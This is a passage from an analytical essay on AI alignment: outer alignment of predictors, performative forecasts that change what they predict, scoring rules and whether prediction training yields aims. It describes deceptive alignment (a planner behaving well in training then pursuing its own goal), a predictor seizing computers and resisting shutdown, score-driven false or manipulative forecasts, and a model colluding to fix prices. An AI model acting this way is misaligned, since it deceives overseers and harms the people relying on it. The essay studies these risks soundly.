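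Hubinger could reply that the memorising model is intent aligned in his weak sense, as long as its answers do no harm. The definition would then be consistent, but it wouldn't be much use to developers. Suppose a weather model gives perfect forecasts for every date except 29 February, when it always gives a false one. The model is optimal only if the forecasting office closes before it has to forecast that date. Developers would have to know every question a model will ever receive before they could say whether it is optimal.

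Unlabelled text raises a further difficulty, which seems more serious. The questions users ask give us the inputs but not the correct outputs. When someone types half a sentence that has never appeared anywhere, no later event shows how it should have ended, so we can't calculate the model's loss on that prompt.

Hubinger conceded something close to this when Ngo asked which environment the definition refers to, given that the world keeps changing. He said he meant the deployment environment, and that change alone wasn't a problem because a fuller description of the world can include it. But he added that the original reward function "might not really be well-defined over the whole world", and he thought outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept" at that point. He was discussing agents trained by reward, but next-word loss has the same limitation, since it is defined only where there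 is a next word.

### Whether prediction needs a prior

The commenter who called Finnveden's claim "technically true" also argued that prediction isn't a well-defined optimisation problem. Choosing a loss such as squared error isn't enough to define it, because developers want to minimise expected loss on new cases, and they can't calculate an expectation without a prior. Finding the most probable explanation under a stated prior is well defined, and so is minimising squared error plus a specified complexity penalty. On this view, we should ask whether each of these targets is outer aligned, rather than whether "prediction" in general is.

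If we do this, the distinction between outer and inner alignment becomes less clear. A prior that contains hostile programs makes a bad target, so a target is outer aligned only if it also discourages such programs. The commenter saw this as a problem for the existing terminology, because an objective would then have to be inner aligned to count as outer aligned.

John Wentworth made a related argument in a comment on Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). Suppose a classifier's loss function swaps "true" and "false" before it calculates the error. Everyone would call this a mistake in the objective, but developers could get exactly the same result by swapping the labels in the dataset instead. Wentworth concluded that there is no line between a bad objective and bad training data, and that a loss function can't be aligned or misaligned apart from the data and the prior.

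Demski replied that Wentworth was describing problems in which we have everything we need to score each option. In what Demski called optimisation under uncertainty, we don't have enough information to do this. A prior is one way to fill the gap, and he preferred to group it with the search method as part of the inductive bias. The weather model fits his description well. Its developers want a low squared error on the days it will face. They can't calculate that error yet, so they need a prior to aim for the target. But they can define the target without a prior, since they can measure the error once those days have passed.

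His reply works less well for new prompts. If no event will ever show which continuation was correct, there may be no independently correct continuation for a prior to help us find. The prior, or some other way of extending the data, then partly determines which continuation is correct. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argued similarly that many standard learning methods take a model of the problem as an input alongside the data, and that we should judge such a method by how well it does relative to the model we give it. Likewise, a text predictor can be optimal only relative to a chosen extension of its data.

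### What naming HCH supplies

HCH doesn't have this problem, because Hugh and his helpers would give some answer to any question, whether or not anyone ever asks it. Once the developers specify details such as which Hugh they mean, how long he has and what he knows about the date, $D(y \mid x)$ has a value for every $x$. Perfect imitation of Hugh is then defined, though training may fail to achieve it and Hugh's answers may be wrong.

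This holds even for strange questions. If someone sends Hugh the factors of RSA-2048, he can multiply them, find to his surprise that they are correct, and reply. The definition holds Hugh and his world fixed and changes only the message he receives, as with the photograph. A predictor of internet text must instead infer what sort of world would contain that message, and its prediction depends on how someone chose to extend the data.

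This supports Dai's doubt about whether Hubinger's notion covered predictors of anything other than HCH. The weather determines whether a rain forecast is correct, so we can identify the optimal weather models even if it is odd to call them aligned. If people can ask a predictor to continue any text at all, someone must define the correct continuations before Hubinger's test can be applied. Two developers could use the same loss and training text but define the correct continuations differently, and so disagree about which models are optimal without either being mistaken.

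## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can eventually be checked against what happens, but publishing it can also affect what happens. Suppose a newspaper uses an AI system to forecast whether a local bank will suffer a run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank can't pay them all. If the newspaper prints a chance below 50%, few people panic and the true chance of a run is 5%. If it prints 50% or more, people rush to the bank and the true chance is 99%.

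The newspaper would be right if it printed either 5% or 99%. If it printed 30%, it would be wrong, because the true chance would then be 5%. Researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes the chance of what it predicts. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is correct once people have reacted to it, so in the bank example 5% and 99% are both fixed points.

A rain forecast can't change the chance of rain, but the chance of a run depends on the forecast. If we write that chance as $f(p)$, the average squared error is

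$$L(p) = (p - f(p))^2 + f(p)\,(1 - f(p)).$$

The first term is zero at both fixed points. The second is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$ for the forecast of 5% and $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$ for the forecast of 99%. A system that chose its forecasts to get the lowest error would therefore choose 99% and start the run. It would do this even with no preference for bank failures, because expected squared error is lower when the outcome is more certain. If the calmer forecast left only a 0.5% chance of a run, its error would be about 0.005, and the system would choose that forecast instead.

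Demski explored this incentive in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a story in which people building a general-purpose prediction machine worry that it will steer events to make its predictions come true. Finnveden, who cited the story, gave an extreme case: the world would be pretty predictable if everyone were dead.

The usual theory of scoring rules leaves out the possibility that a prediction changes what it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper that explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. The guarantee that honesty gets the best expected score depends on that assumption.

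### When a false forecast scores best

The bank forecaster's 99% was accurate, but in other cases a system can get its best score only by giving an inaccurate forecast. Suppose a radio station forecasts whether a town's petrol stations will run dry, and some drivers fill up early when they hear that a shortage is likely. After a forecast of $p$, the true chance of a shortage is $f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p$. The only accurate forecast is 20%, but it doesn't have the lowest error.

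| Forecast | True chance after the forecast | Error from inaccuracy | Error from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.0025 | 0.1275 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The total is $0.1 + 0.3p$, so the best forecast is 0%. The station would tell drivers that a shortage is impossible when there is a 10% chance of one.

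*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that changing to another strictly proper rule doesn't remove the problem. For every such rule and every forecast short of certainty, there is some pattern of influence under which that forecast is the only accurate one but a false forecast scores better. This can happen even if people's reactions dampen the forecast's influence, as in the petrol example, where raising the forecast by ten points raises the true chance by only five.

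For squared error, we can find the reason by differentiating $L$:

$$L'(p) = 2\,(p - f(p)) + f'(p)\,(1 - 2p).$$

If a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has the lowest error, this expression must be zero. When the forecast is accurate, the first term is zero, so the second must be zero too. That happens only if the forecast is exactly 50% or if a tiny change in it would have no effect on the event. Oesterheld and colleagues proved more generally that if the influence varies smoothly and we draw it at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, the chance that a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both optimal and accurate is zero. The bank was an exception because changing the forecast from 5% to 6% would not have affected the depositors.

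The same equation gives the size of the error. At a best forecast between 0 and 1,

$$|p - f(p)| = |f'(p)| \times \left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

Suppose the petrol forecast had less influence, with $f(p) = 0.16 + 0.2p$. The accurate forecast would still be 20%, but the best-scoring one would be 10%, which would make the true chance 18%. In simulations with the quadratic rule, which is equivalent to squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

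Their own bank example combines both problems. The chance of a run after a forecast of $p$ is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9),$$

which makes 10%, 60% and 90% accurate. Under squared error, the accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% tie at 0.09. But a forecast of 100% has an average error of only 0.054, because it raises the chance of a run to 94.6%. The best-scoring forecaster would then exaggerate the danger and also bring most of it about.

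### Changing the scoring rule

Whoever sets the scoring rule may be able to reduce these incentives. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models forecasts of yes-or-no events in a setting with audits and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, suitable rules can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to an accurate one as we like, provided the forecast's influence on the event is limited.

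Suppose a rule rewards forecasts, and let $G(p)$ be the average reward for an honest forecast when the true chance is $p$. The error of a best forecast between 0 and 1 is then $|f'(p)|$ times $|G'(p)|/G''(p)$, so a rule leaves little to gain from a false forecast if $G$ curves sharply compared with its slope. If $G(p) = e^{-50p}$, the ratio $|G'(p)|/G''(p)$ is 1/50 everywhere. In the original petrol example, the best forecast is then 18% and the true chance is 19%.

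This rule also gives a higher reward when a shortage is unlikely. If the newspaper used it for the bank, the forecaster would prefer 5% to 99%. With $e^{50p}$ instead, forecasts would be just as accurate but the forecaster would prefer the run, so whoever chooses the sign of the exponent is deciding which outcome to encourage. The rewards also become tiny at one end of the scale. Under the first rule, an honest forecast of 90% gets an average reward of about $3 \times 10^{-20}$, which would be a very weak training signal.

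Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no scoring rule can make their bound on the error arbitrarily small when there are more than two possible outcomes, as in a forecast of which of five parties will win an election.

### Choosing between accurate forecasts

Even a rule that guaranteed accuracy wouldn't settle whether the newspaper should print 5% or 99%. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who co-wrote the scoring-rule paper, thought an oracle should ideally choose the forecast that is better for humanity, but it would need to know what is better for humanity. They pointed out that this brings back an outer alignment question people had hoped to avoid by using oracles, similar to the one for an AI that acts directly on the world.

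They had some reason to expect that self-fulfilling forecasts would often look good to the people who read them. If people read a forecast that their plans will end badly, they can change those plans, and the forecast won't come true. A forecast only has to look good enough for people to go along with it, so there may be little pressure to make it look even better at the expense of being good. However, Hudson and Treutlein recognised that this reasoning fails when each person benefits from a reaction that hurts everyone, such as selling shares because prices are about to fall. A depositor who reads the 99% forecast is in that position, because she would like the bank to survive but would still rather get her money out first.

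The incentive to pick 99% also depends on what the system has learned to do. Suppose forecasting 80% for some event would make its probability 80%, and forecasting 30% would make it 30%. A system that maximises its expected score picks 80%, because the outcome is then more certain. A system that reports its estimated probabilities doesn't favour either forecast. On historical data, which no forecast can affect, the two systems behave identically.

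Hudson and Treutlein thought training might favour the truthful system because it is simpler. Both systems have to estimate the probabilities, but the score maximiser also has to work out what to report given those estimates. This is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't rule out a bank run. A truthful system would still need some way to break the tie, and its choice could start a run even if it had no preference for one.

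### Forecasts for each possible decision

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) considers a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast for such a patient can be accurate. If the forecast is over 70%, she gets the extra care and her chance of death falls to 20%. If it is 70% or less, she doesn't get the care and her chance stays at 90%. The forecast with the lowest average error is exactly 70%, which leaves her without the extra care.

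The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each decision it might make. Both can be accurate, because each assumes a particular decision. But the hospital can check only the forecast for the decision it makes. If the predictor answers honestly, the hospital gives the extra care and the average squared error is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. If the predictor says 90% without the care and 95% with it, the hospital withholds the care, so it never tests the false 95% figure, and the average squared error is only 0.09.

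Othman and Sandholm showed earlier that this is a general problem with a single predictor. If the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, the decision maker can't rely on the forecasts to lead her to the action she prefers. A rule that treated outcomes differently might work, but to write one she would have to specify how much she values each outcome.

Hudson solved this by using two predictors and giving each its own score minus the other's. Suppose both claim that patients who get the extra care have a 95% chance of death. The hospital withholds the care, and the predictors do equally well, so each ends up with zero. If one switches to the honest figure of 20%, the hospital gives the extra care, because it goes by the more favourable forecast for each decision. The honest predictor then has an average error of 0.16 and the other has 0.7225, so the honest one ends up with 0.5625 and the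 other with −0.5625. Neither can gain by steering the hospital towards a more predictable outcome, since predictability helps both equally.

Hudson's main theorem covers two or more predictors that all know the true probabilities. In any equilibrium, where no predictor could do better by changing only its own answers, the hospital takes the action it would choose if it knew those probabilities too. Hudson also proved that, among rules that treat outcomes alike, only this kind of competition gives the required incentives. He concluded that training is unlikely to produce these incentives by accident.

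The list of decisions has to be detailed enough to include the choices a prediction could influence. If a diner asks only how much she would enjoy each restaurant, a predictor could still influence her choice of dish by giving a gloomy forecast that makes her order something cheap. Hudson showed that even a very long list is manageable because the decision maker can repeatedly divide it in half, so searching 1,000 options takes about ten comparisons.

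Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user tended to choose actions with better predicted results. He deliberately let training take account of how each forecast changed the user's choice. Without the competitive score, the models steered the user towards predictable actions. Their forecasts became more accurate for the actions she chose but less accurate across the full set, and her results stopped improving. With the score, accuracy and the user's results both kept improving. In a second experiment, competition between two slightly different forecasts from one model removed manipulation that the model had already learned, and did so faster than training in which forecasts had no influence.

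These experiments show that the method can work when training directly rewards manipulation, though the setting was very simple. Hudson left more complex environments and predictors with different information for future work. The basic theorem only removes the benefit of lying about actions the user rejects, and doesn't give predictors a positive reason to be honest about them. Hudson showed that some randomness in choosing among acceptable actions can supply one. The theorem also assumes that each predictor tries only to maximize its own score. Two predictors with some other shared aim could both tell the hospital 95%, and each would score zero, as they would if both were honest.

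### Whether ordinary training rewards influence

So far, the argument has concerned systems that choose forecasts for their score. Training doesn't necessarily produce such a system, because each correction to the network doesn't account for the forecast's effect on the outcome. If the forecast was $p$ and the outcome was $y$, the correction moves $p$ towards $y$. On average, the forecast therefore moves towards $f(p)$ and stops only at a fixed point.

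In the original petrol example, training moves a network's forecast from 0% to 20%, where it matches the probability it produces, even though the average error rises from 0.10 to 0.16. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly found that repeated gradient descent, repeated retraining and prediction markets lead to fixed points or close to them. The hospital example has no fixed point, so the forecast keeps moving back and forth across 70%.

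This makes the forecasts accurate but only partly helps the bank. The forecast the newspaper prints depends on where the network happened to start. A network that starts at 30% will end up at 5%, and one that starts at 60% will end up at 99%. Training didn't reward the second network for causing runs, but its forecast still causes them.

Finnveden made a related argument about a forecast's effect on later questions. Suppose the answer "X" is slightly wrong but leads the developers to ask ten easy questions next. With invented numbers, X might add 0.1 to the loss now and reduce the loss on each of the ten questions by 0.05, a net reduction of 0.4. A system that minimised its total loss would say X. Finnveden thought ordinary supervised learning would teach a network not to say X, because training would correct that answer every time the network gave it. The easy questions might slow this down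 by producing weaker corrections, but he expected the network to stop saying X eventually. He also thought a network wouldn't learn to avoid a correct answer that led to ten hard questions, though he wasn't sure training would converge in that case.

Shah tentatively agreed about plain gradient descent, but said he wouldn't be surprised to be totally wrong, since the example breaks the usual assumptions of machine learning. He expected the opposite result in some cases where developers add an outer loop that tunes the training settings. The outer loop compares whole networks after many questions, so it can select one that made its later questions easier. Shah thought this would depend on how often the tuning happened and which settings it could change.

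Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a simple task. At each step, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best honest prediction for both is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step and therefore easy to predict. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions give a total average squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises its error from 1 to about 1.25 but removes the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25.

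Models trained with plain gradient descent passed the test because they did not exploit this opportunity. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several models in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of models from the best 20%. They judged each model by its loss at the last step before each replacement. This could lead to high levels of failure on the test, even though the loss function was the same. A model that predicts more than 0.5 for the second number does well at that last step, so population-based training can copy it before gradient descent has corrected the prediction.

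They found a similar pattern in a simulated news feed, where recommenders trained this way changed users' interests earlier, faster and by more. One remedy was to keep moving the models between separate copies of the environment, so that no model would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news feed.

The experiment supports both Finnveden and Shah. Finnveden was right that influencing events can lower a system's loss without ordinary training teaching the system to do it. But developers can't rely on this if they also select models by their results. Suppose the newspaper tries out two forecasting systems at similar banks and keeps the one with the lower average error. If the first always prints 5% and the second always prints 99%, it will keep the second, whose forecasts cause runs, even if neither system has learned to manipulate anyone.

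Influence could matter even without selection. Hudson noted that a model might itself search for forecasts with high expected scores, or generalise badly from historical data to a world that its forecasts can affect. If the model optimised across all its forecasts together, Hudson and Treutlein suggested, it might maximise its total accuracy by attracting a rapid stream of easy questions, or minimise its total inaccuracy by discouraging people from asking any.

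### How the definitions handle the bank

The loss function for the newspaper's system fails Hubinger's test. If we measure the loss after publication, every optimal model prints 99%, which isn't what the newspaper or the depositors want. Finnveden would instead call a model optimal if it gets each answer right. Models that print 5% and models that print 99% are then both optimal, so the loss still fails the test. Finnveden made an exception for cases like this because, unlike in his main argument, a perfect predictor here can work against people.

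HCH avoids the problem only if Hugh asks sensible questions, because the equation $M = \mathrm{Amp}(M)$ is itself a fixed-point condition. If Hugh gave the model the council's whole question about the bridge and repeated the model's answer, "repair" and "replace" would both satisfy the equation. This couldn't happen in the fifteen-person tree because each Hugh asked a smaller question than the one he received, and those at the bottom used price lists.

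On Shah's view, we would ask whether the forecast is safe to publish. A number between 0 and 1 seemed nearly harmless in a weather report, but a bank can fail because of how depositors react to such a number. As one cautious policy, Oesterheld and colleagues suggested that a system that reports fixed points be used only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable. Under this policy, the newspaper would not ask about the bank.

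The honesty view rules out the petrol forecast of 0%, because the system would expect a 10% chance of a shortage after making it. Oesterheld and colleagues adopted fixed points as their standard of honesty for this reason. But an honest system can forecast either a 5% or a 99% chance of a bank run. A counterfactual oracle would give a single answer, the chance of a run if nobody read the forecast.

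In the design for Scientist AI by Bengio and colleagues, the predictor forecasts the effects of releasing each answer, and the scaffold chooses what to release. For the bank, the predictor should assign a run a 5% chance if a forecast of 5% is published and a 99% chance if a forecast of 99% is published. Each question has one correct answer under the posterior, so the predictor doesn't have to choose between fixed points. The developers could help it learn about such effects by setting up toy situations in which forecasts influence events and adding the results to the dataset.

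The scaffold then looks for a forecast $q$ that the predictor would still give after taking its release into account:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\text{release } q)\big).$$

If there are several, the scaffold must choose among them by explicit, audited criteria. It might choose the one with the lowest predicted chance of harm, which for the bank is 5%. This is better than leaving the choice to a score or to the network's starting point, because people can inspect the rule and object to it.

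If no forecast satisfies the equation, Bengio and colleagues say the scaffold can release one that comes as close as possible. That rule would work badly in Hudson's hospital. A forecast of 70% misses the resulting chance of death by 20 percentage points, and any forecast above 70% misses by more than 50. The scaffold would therefore release 70%, and the patient wouldn't get the extra care. The guardrail might not block that forecast, because if the hospital's default is ordinary treatment, she wouldn't get the extra care without a forecast either. The hospital should instead ask for her chance of death with and without the extra care. If the predictor is disinterested, it has no incentive to misreport either figure, so the hospital doesn't need a second predictor to keep it honest.

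Audited criteria work well for the bank because almost everyone wants to avoid a run, but other choices are harder. Suppose a widely trusted system could make a share price settle at either £8 or £10 by forecasting that price. Current shareholders would prefer £10, while someone saving to buy the shares would prefer £8. An auditor could check whether the scaffold followed its rule, but someone would still have to decide whose interests the rule should favour.

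## Whether a system trained only to predict acquires aims of its own

An audited rule for choosing a share-price forecast is of little use if the predictor has its own preference about the price. A prediction loss doesn't reward such a preference but, as Christiano warned, a system's training objective doesn't determine its motives. If prediction training never produces aims, we don't need the concept of "trying" to describe predictors and can judge them entirely by their answers. If it sometimes does, any definition of alignment that mentions only the loss or the target is incomplete, because two networks could have the same training objective and accuracy record but be trying to do different things.

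### Why a predictor might plan

Suppose a very large weather model has one minute of computing time to forecast tomorrow's rain. It can simulate an offshore storm in detail or check whether a strange pressure reading is a fault, but not both. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that predicting well sometimes requires choosing where to direct attention, and that these choices must serve a goal, in this case an accurate forecast. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and no interference. With a thousand more computers, the model could do both tasks. A capable enough system might therefore try to take control of those computers and of the people who could switch them off.

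A network might learn to take over computers even if it never does so in training. Training has already shaped thousands of small decisions per second about which inputs to examine and which calculations to continue, all to improve accuracy. If the network becomes able to break into other machines, using that ability to predict better would be a natural extension of what it already does. This isn't logically necessary, since a network could understand hacking without ever doing any. The claim is that training develops general abilities only because the network uses them to improve its predictions, so a very general predictor will tend to be a planner too.

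Hubinger and four co-authors raised a different possibility in their 2019 paper on learned optimisation. The planner's goal might be something other than accuracy that merely went along with good performance in training, like the green arrow in the mazes. If such a planner understood that it was in training, it could perform well to avoid being changed and then pursue its own goal after deployment.

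### The case that imitators are safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that systems trained to imitate people probably pose no existential threat. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would be easy to tell apart from any human, so it would be very bad at its task. Cohen and Hutter then answer six opposing arguments, including the malign-prior argument.

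Their opening argument has a gap, because nobody knows what people would do with total power. It is more convincing for imitators that are about as capable as the people they imitate, since such imitators would probably never have that power. It also doesn't cover predictors of share prices or the weather.

Cohen and Hutter, replying to Yudkowsky's argument about attention, don't dispute that a predictor may contain a planner. They first point out that an accurate answer to the current question is a short-term goal, for which taking over the world is less obviously useful. Their main reply is that the planner will probably represent its choices as affecting only which calculation runs next and how accurate the result is, and so will see no opportunity to take over anything. It could instead represent those choices as changing the state of a machine on Earth, with possible effects on other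 machines. Both representations fit everything the planner has observed, because engineers build computers so that a calculation doesn't affect the outside world before it finishes, but Cohen and Hutter think the first is much simpler.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the second representation adds complexity, even though a predictor of human behaviour already has to model the Earth, including its computers. They distinguish knowing what happens on Earth from knowing what would happen if the planner chose differently. To predict the effects of a different choice, the planner's model has to alter one particular computer to match that choice. The laws of physics don't supply this link, so it has to be added to the model.

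They don't estimate how much complexity the link would add. It might not add much, because a text predictor learns from many descriptions of neural networks running in data centres. Their premise also fits a language model that can search the web partway through a task less well than it fits a network that computes one forecast and stops, because each search visibly changes what the model reads next.

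The argument from learned optimisation requires a planner with more elaborate beliefs, namely that it is running on a machine, that training will change it if it answers badly, and that its answers will affect the world later. Cohen and Hutter note that the examples in the 2019 paper concern agents trained by reward, so they had to construct a version for imitators, though they say Hubinger thinks the argument applies to any kind of machine learning. They object that training gives the planner no reason to consider anything beyond the next adjustment to the network, because it can direct the calculation just as well if it represents the world as ending when the calculation ends.

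They also doubt that the planner would survive training. The network must contain some part that works out what a person would do, and during training the planner's only useful job is to approve that part's answer. "A rock could do that," they write. They therefore expect training to replace the planner with something that always approves, or to reuse its parameters for something helpful. They compare this to a network that learns to identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists on audio recordings. If developers then train it only on pictures, its ability to identify artists will fade as the shared parameters adapt to pictures.

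Cohen and Hutter say that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. It also doesn't apply to a planner that directs attention. Such a planner does more than approve answers, and there would be a reason for training to keep it. If it also had some other aim, their defence would depend mainly on the claim that the planner wouldn't represent its choices as affecting the outside world.

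Yudkowsky further argued in 2023 that if a system can simulate a human working out how to reach a goal, it contains the ability to do that kind of reasoning. Cohen and Hutter reply that an ability to plan isn't an aim. Suppose a network is predicting the emails of a woman who wants a factory to make computers for her. It may contain a routine that produces a plan from her goal, her possible actions and their effects. But the factory won't make the computers unless someone sends the emails and pays it. The same routine may plan a sonnet when the next prompt comes from a poet.

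This seems to explain well how a predictor could do a lot of planning without having aims of its own. It is less reassuring once developers connect the network to a real email account, because the woman's plan would then go ahead whether or not the network had such aims.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), which Cohen and Hutter also co-wrote, offers more formal reassurance. If an event would have been unlikely with the human demonstrator acting throughout, the paper puts an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead. The imitator starts out knowing nothing and asks the demonstrator for help less and less often, whereas a language model in ordinary use has no demonstrator to ask.

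### Measuring goal-directedness

These arguments would be easier to test if researchers could measure "trying". *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, and measures how much attributing goals improves the predictions.

Suppose a system observes $s$ and makes a decision $d$ from $n$ options. Let $U(d,s)$ be how well that decision serves some proposed goal, on average. Someone who assumed that the system had this goal might predict its decisions with the probabilities

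$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(d,s)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta U(d',s)}}.$$

The number $\beta$ says how reliably the system pursues the goal. If $\beta$ is zero, it chooses at random, and if $\beta$ is very large, it almost always chooses the best option. The system's goal-directedness is the advantage that the best such prediction has over a random guess:

$$G = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s)\big] - \ln\frac{1}{n}.$$

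The average covers the decisions the system actually makes. When there are several decisions, the full definition sums the advantage across them.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The best value of $\beta$ is $\ln 2$, which predicts that the mouse will move towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so $G$ is 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, as would one that always ran away from it, because $\beta$ can be negative.

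A system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, so the small weather model scores zero for wanting rain, which seems right. The newspaper that can start a bank run by printing 99%, or avoid one by printing 5%, is a harder case. Suppose its system prints 99% for every bank. We could predict this perfectly by assuming that the system wants bank runs, so it scores 0.69 for that goal, even if it prints 99% only because of where its training started.

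We could separate these cases by including some banks where a forecast of 99% leads the government to prevent the run, while a forecast of 5% lets the run happen. If half the banks are like this, with the two probabilities reversed, a system that aims to cause runs will change its forecast for them and still score 0.69. A system that always forecasts 99% will score zero, because it causes runs no more often than random choices would.

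MacDermott and colleagues also extended the measure to unknown goals by trying many possible utility functions and keeping the highest score. To do this, researchers have to choose which outcomes the utility functions can depend on. If they include the system's own outputs, every system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore thought that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. If researchers leave out the outcome a system actually aims for, its score may be misleadingly low.

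MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only on small grid worlds, where scores fell as the agents behaved more randomly. The measure also describes behaviour only in the situations where someone applies it. The planner in the argument from learned optimisation behaves well throughout training, so measuring its behaviour during training wouldn't reveal its aim. MacDermott and colleagues thought that methods that examine a network's internals might eventually do better.

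### Aims borrowed from the text

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that such a model learns to simulate the people and characters in its training text, including their goals. They gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself. The ambition belongs to the character David, and the model could just as easily have continued a story about someone generous.

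On this view, a base model that answers questions as "an AI assistant" is simulating one more character, and text about AI should affect how that character behaves. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

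The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a much worse case in a 2022 story, where an imitator infers that it is a superintelligent AI in a story about taking over the world and continues as that AI would. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can describe a character who takes over a fictional world but can't write a plan that would work in the real one. An AI could still do a lot of lesser harm with plans a human could write.

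In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about misbehaving AI has this effect. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter base models that differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI. The first learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI with a filter that flagged about 9% of the main training data. The other two learned from the ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other.

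The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503. The base models chose the misaligned option at these rates:

| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
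|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The text clearly changed the models' answers, but the first and third rows are weak evidence that any model had a harmful aim. Choosing at random between the two options would give 50%. If we treat the aligned option as the mouse's cheese, a rate of 45% gives a goal-directedness of about 0.005, while 9% gives about 0.39. By this measure, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI had the clearest aim, but it may just have learned that AI characters usually behave well in the text it predicts. The extra documents about misbehaving AI also had no effect on the questions they didn't cover.

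The timing of the documents supports the same interpretation. Base models changed most when Tice and colleagues added the documents near the end of training, even though this required far fewer of them. If the models had already formed firm aims of their own, we might expect late additions to matter less. But the training was too expensive to repeat from different random starts, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

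Base models seem to have some lasting tendencies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined ten reward models, which score other models' answers and were each built on an existing language model. Those built on Llama favoured words associated with "agency", while those built on Gemma favoured words associated with "communion". The difference remained even when both kinds had the same further training, and the researchers traced it to the word probabilities of the original pretrained models. It could come from differences in the two companies' training data, and a consistent preference for certain words is much less than a plan to bring something about.

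LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that the source labels in Scientist AI's training data would keep the predictor from borrowing aims in this way. The labels may well prevent borrowed aims, but they wouldn't remove any advantage a predictor gains from planning.

### After further training

Most people use language models that have had further training, called post-training, so evidence about these models isn't evidence about pure predictors. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models the same post-training, on example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read ordinary text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had read extra documents about well-behaved AI. The model that had read about misbehaving AI now also did better than the ordinary-text model,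 so bad examples in the training text don't always make the final model worse. None of this post-training used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly refines one character, the Assistant. For example, training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a desire to harm people. Their explanation is that someone who secretly writes insecure code is more likely to be malicious. If the user in each training example asks for insecure code, the model does not become broadly misaligned, because writing it is then just following instructions.

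Researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a remark about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued by naming paperclips. They found it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal, which is a cliché of stories about dangerous AI. *What secret goals does Claude think it has?* reports 100 completions generated in the same way from Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, of which only 13% had to do with paperclips. This suggests that the models were inventing goals to suit the prompt, though a model with a real secret goal might not reveal it.

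Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character accounts for all the goal-directed behaviour of these systems. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise a business's profit, it colluded with other sellers to fix prices. The aim might belong to the character, which was following instructions, or the network might have aims beyond simulating the character. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the idea, asks whether post-training adds goals beyond producing plausible text.

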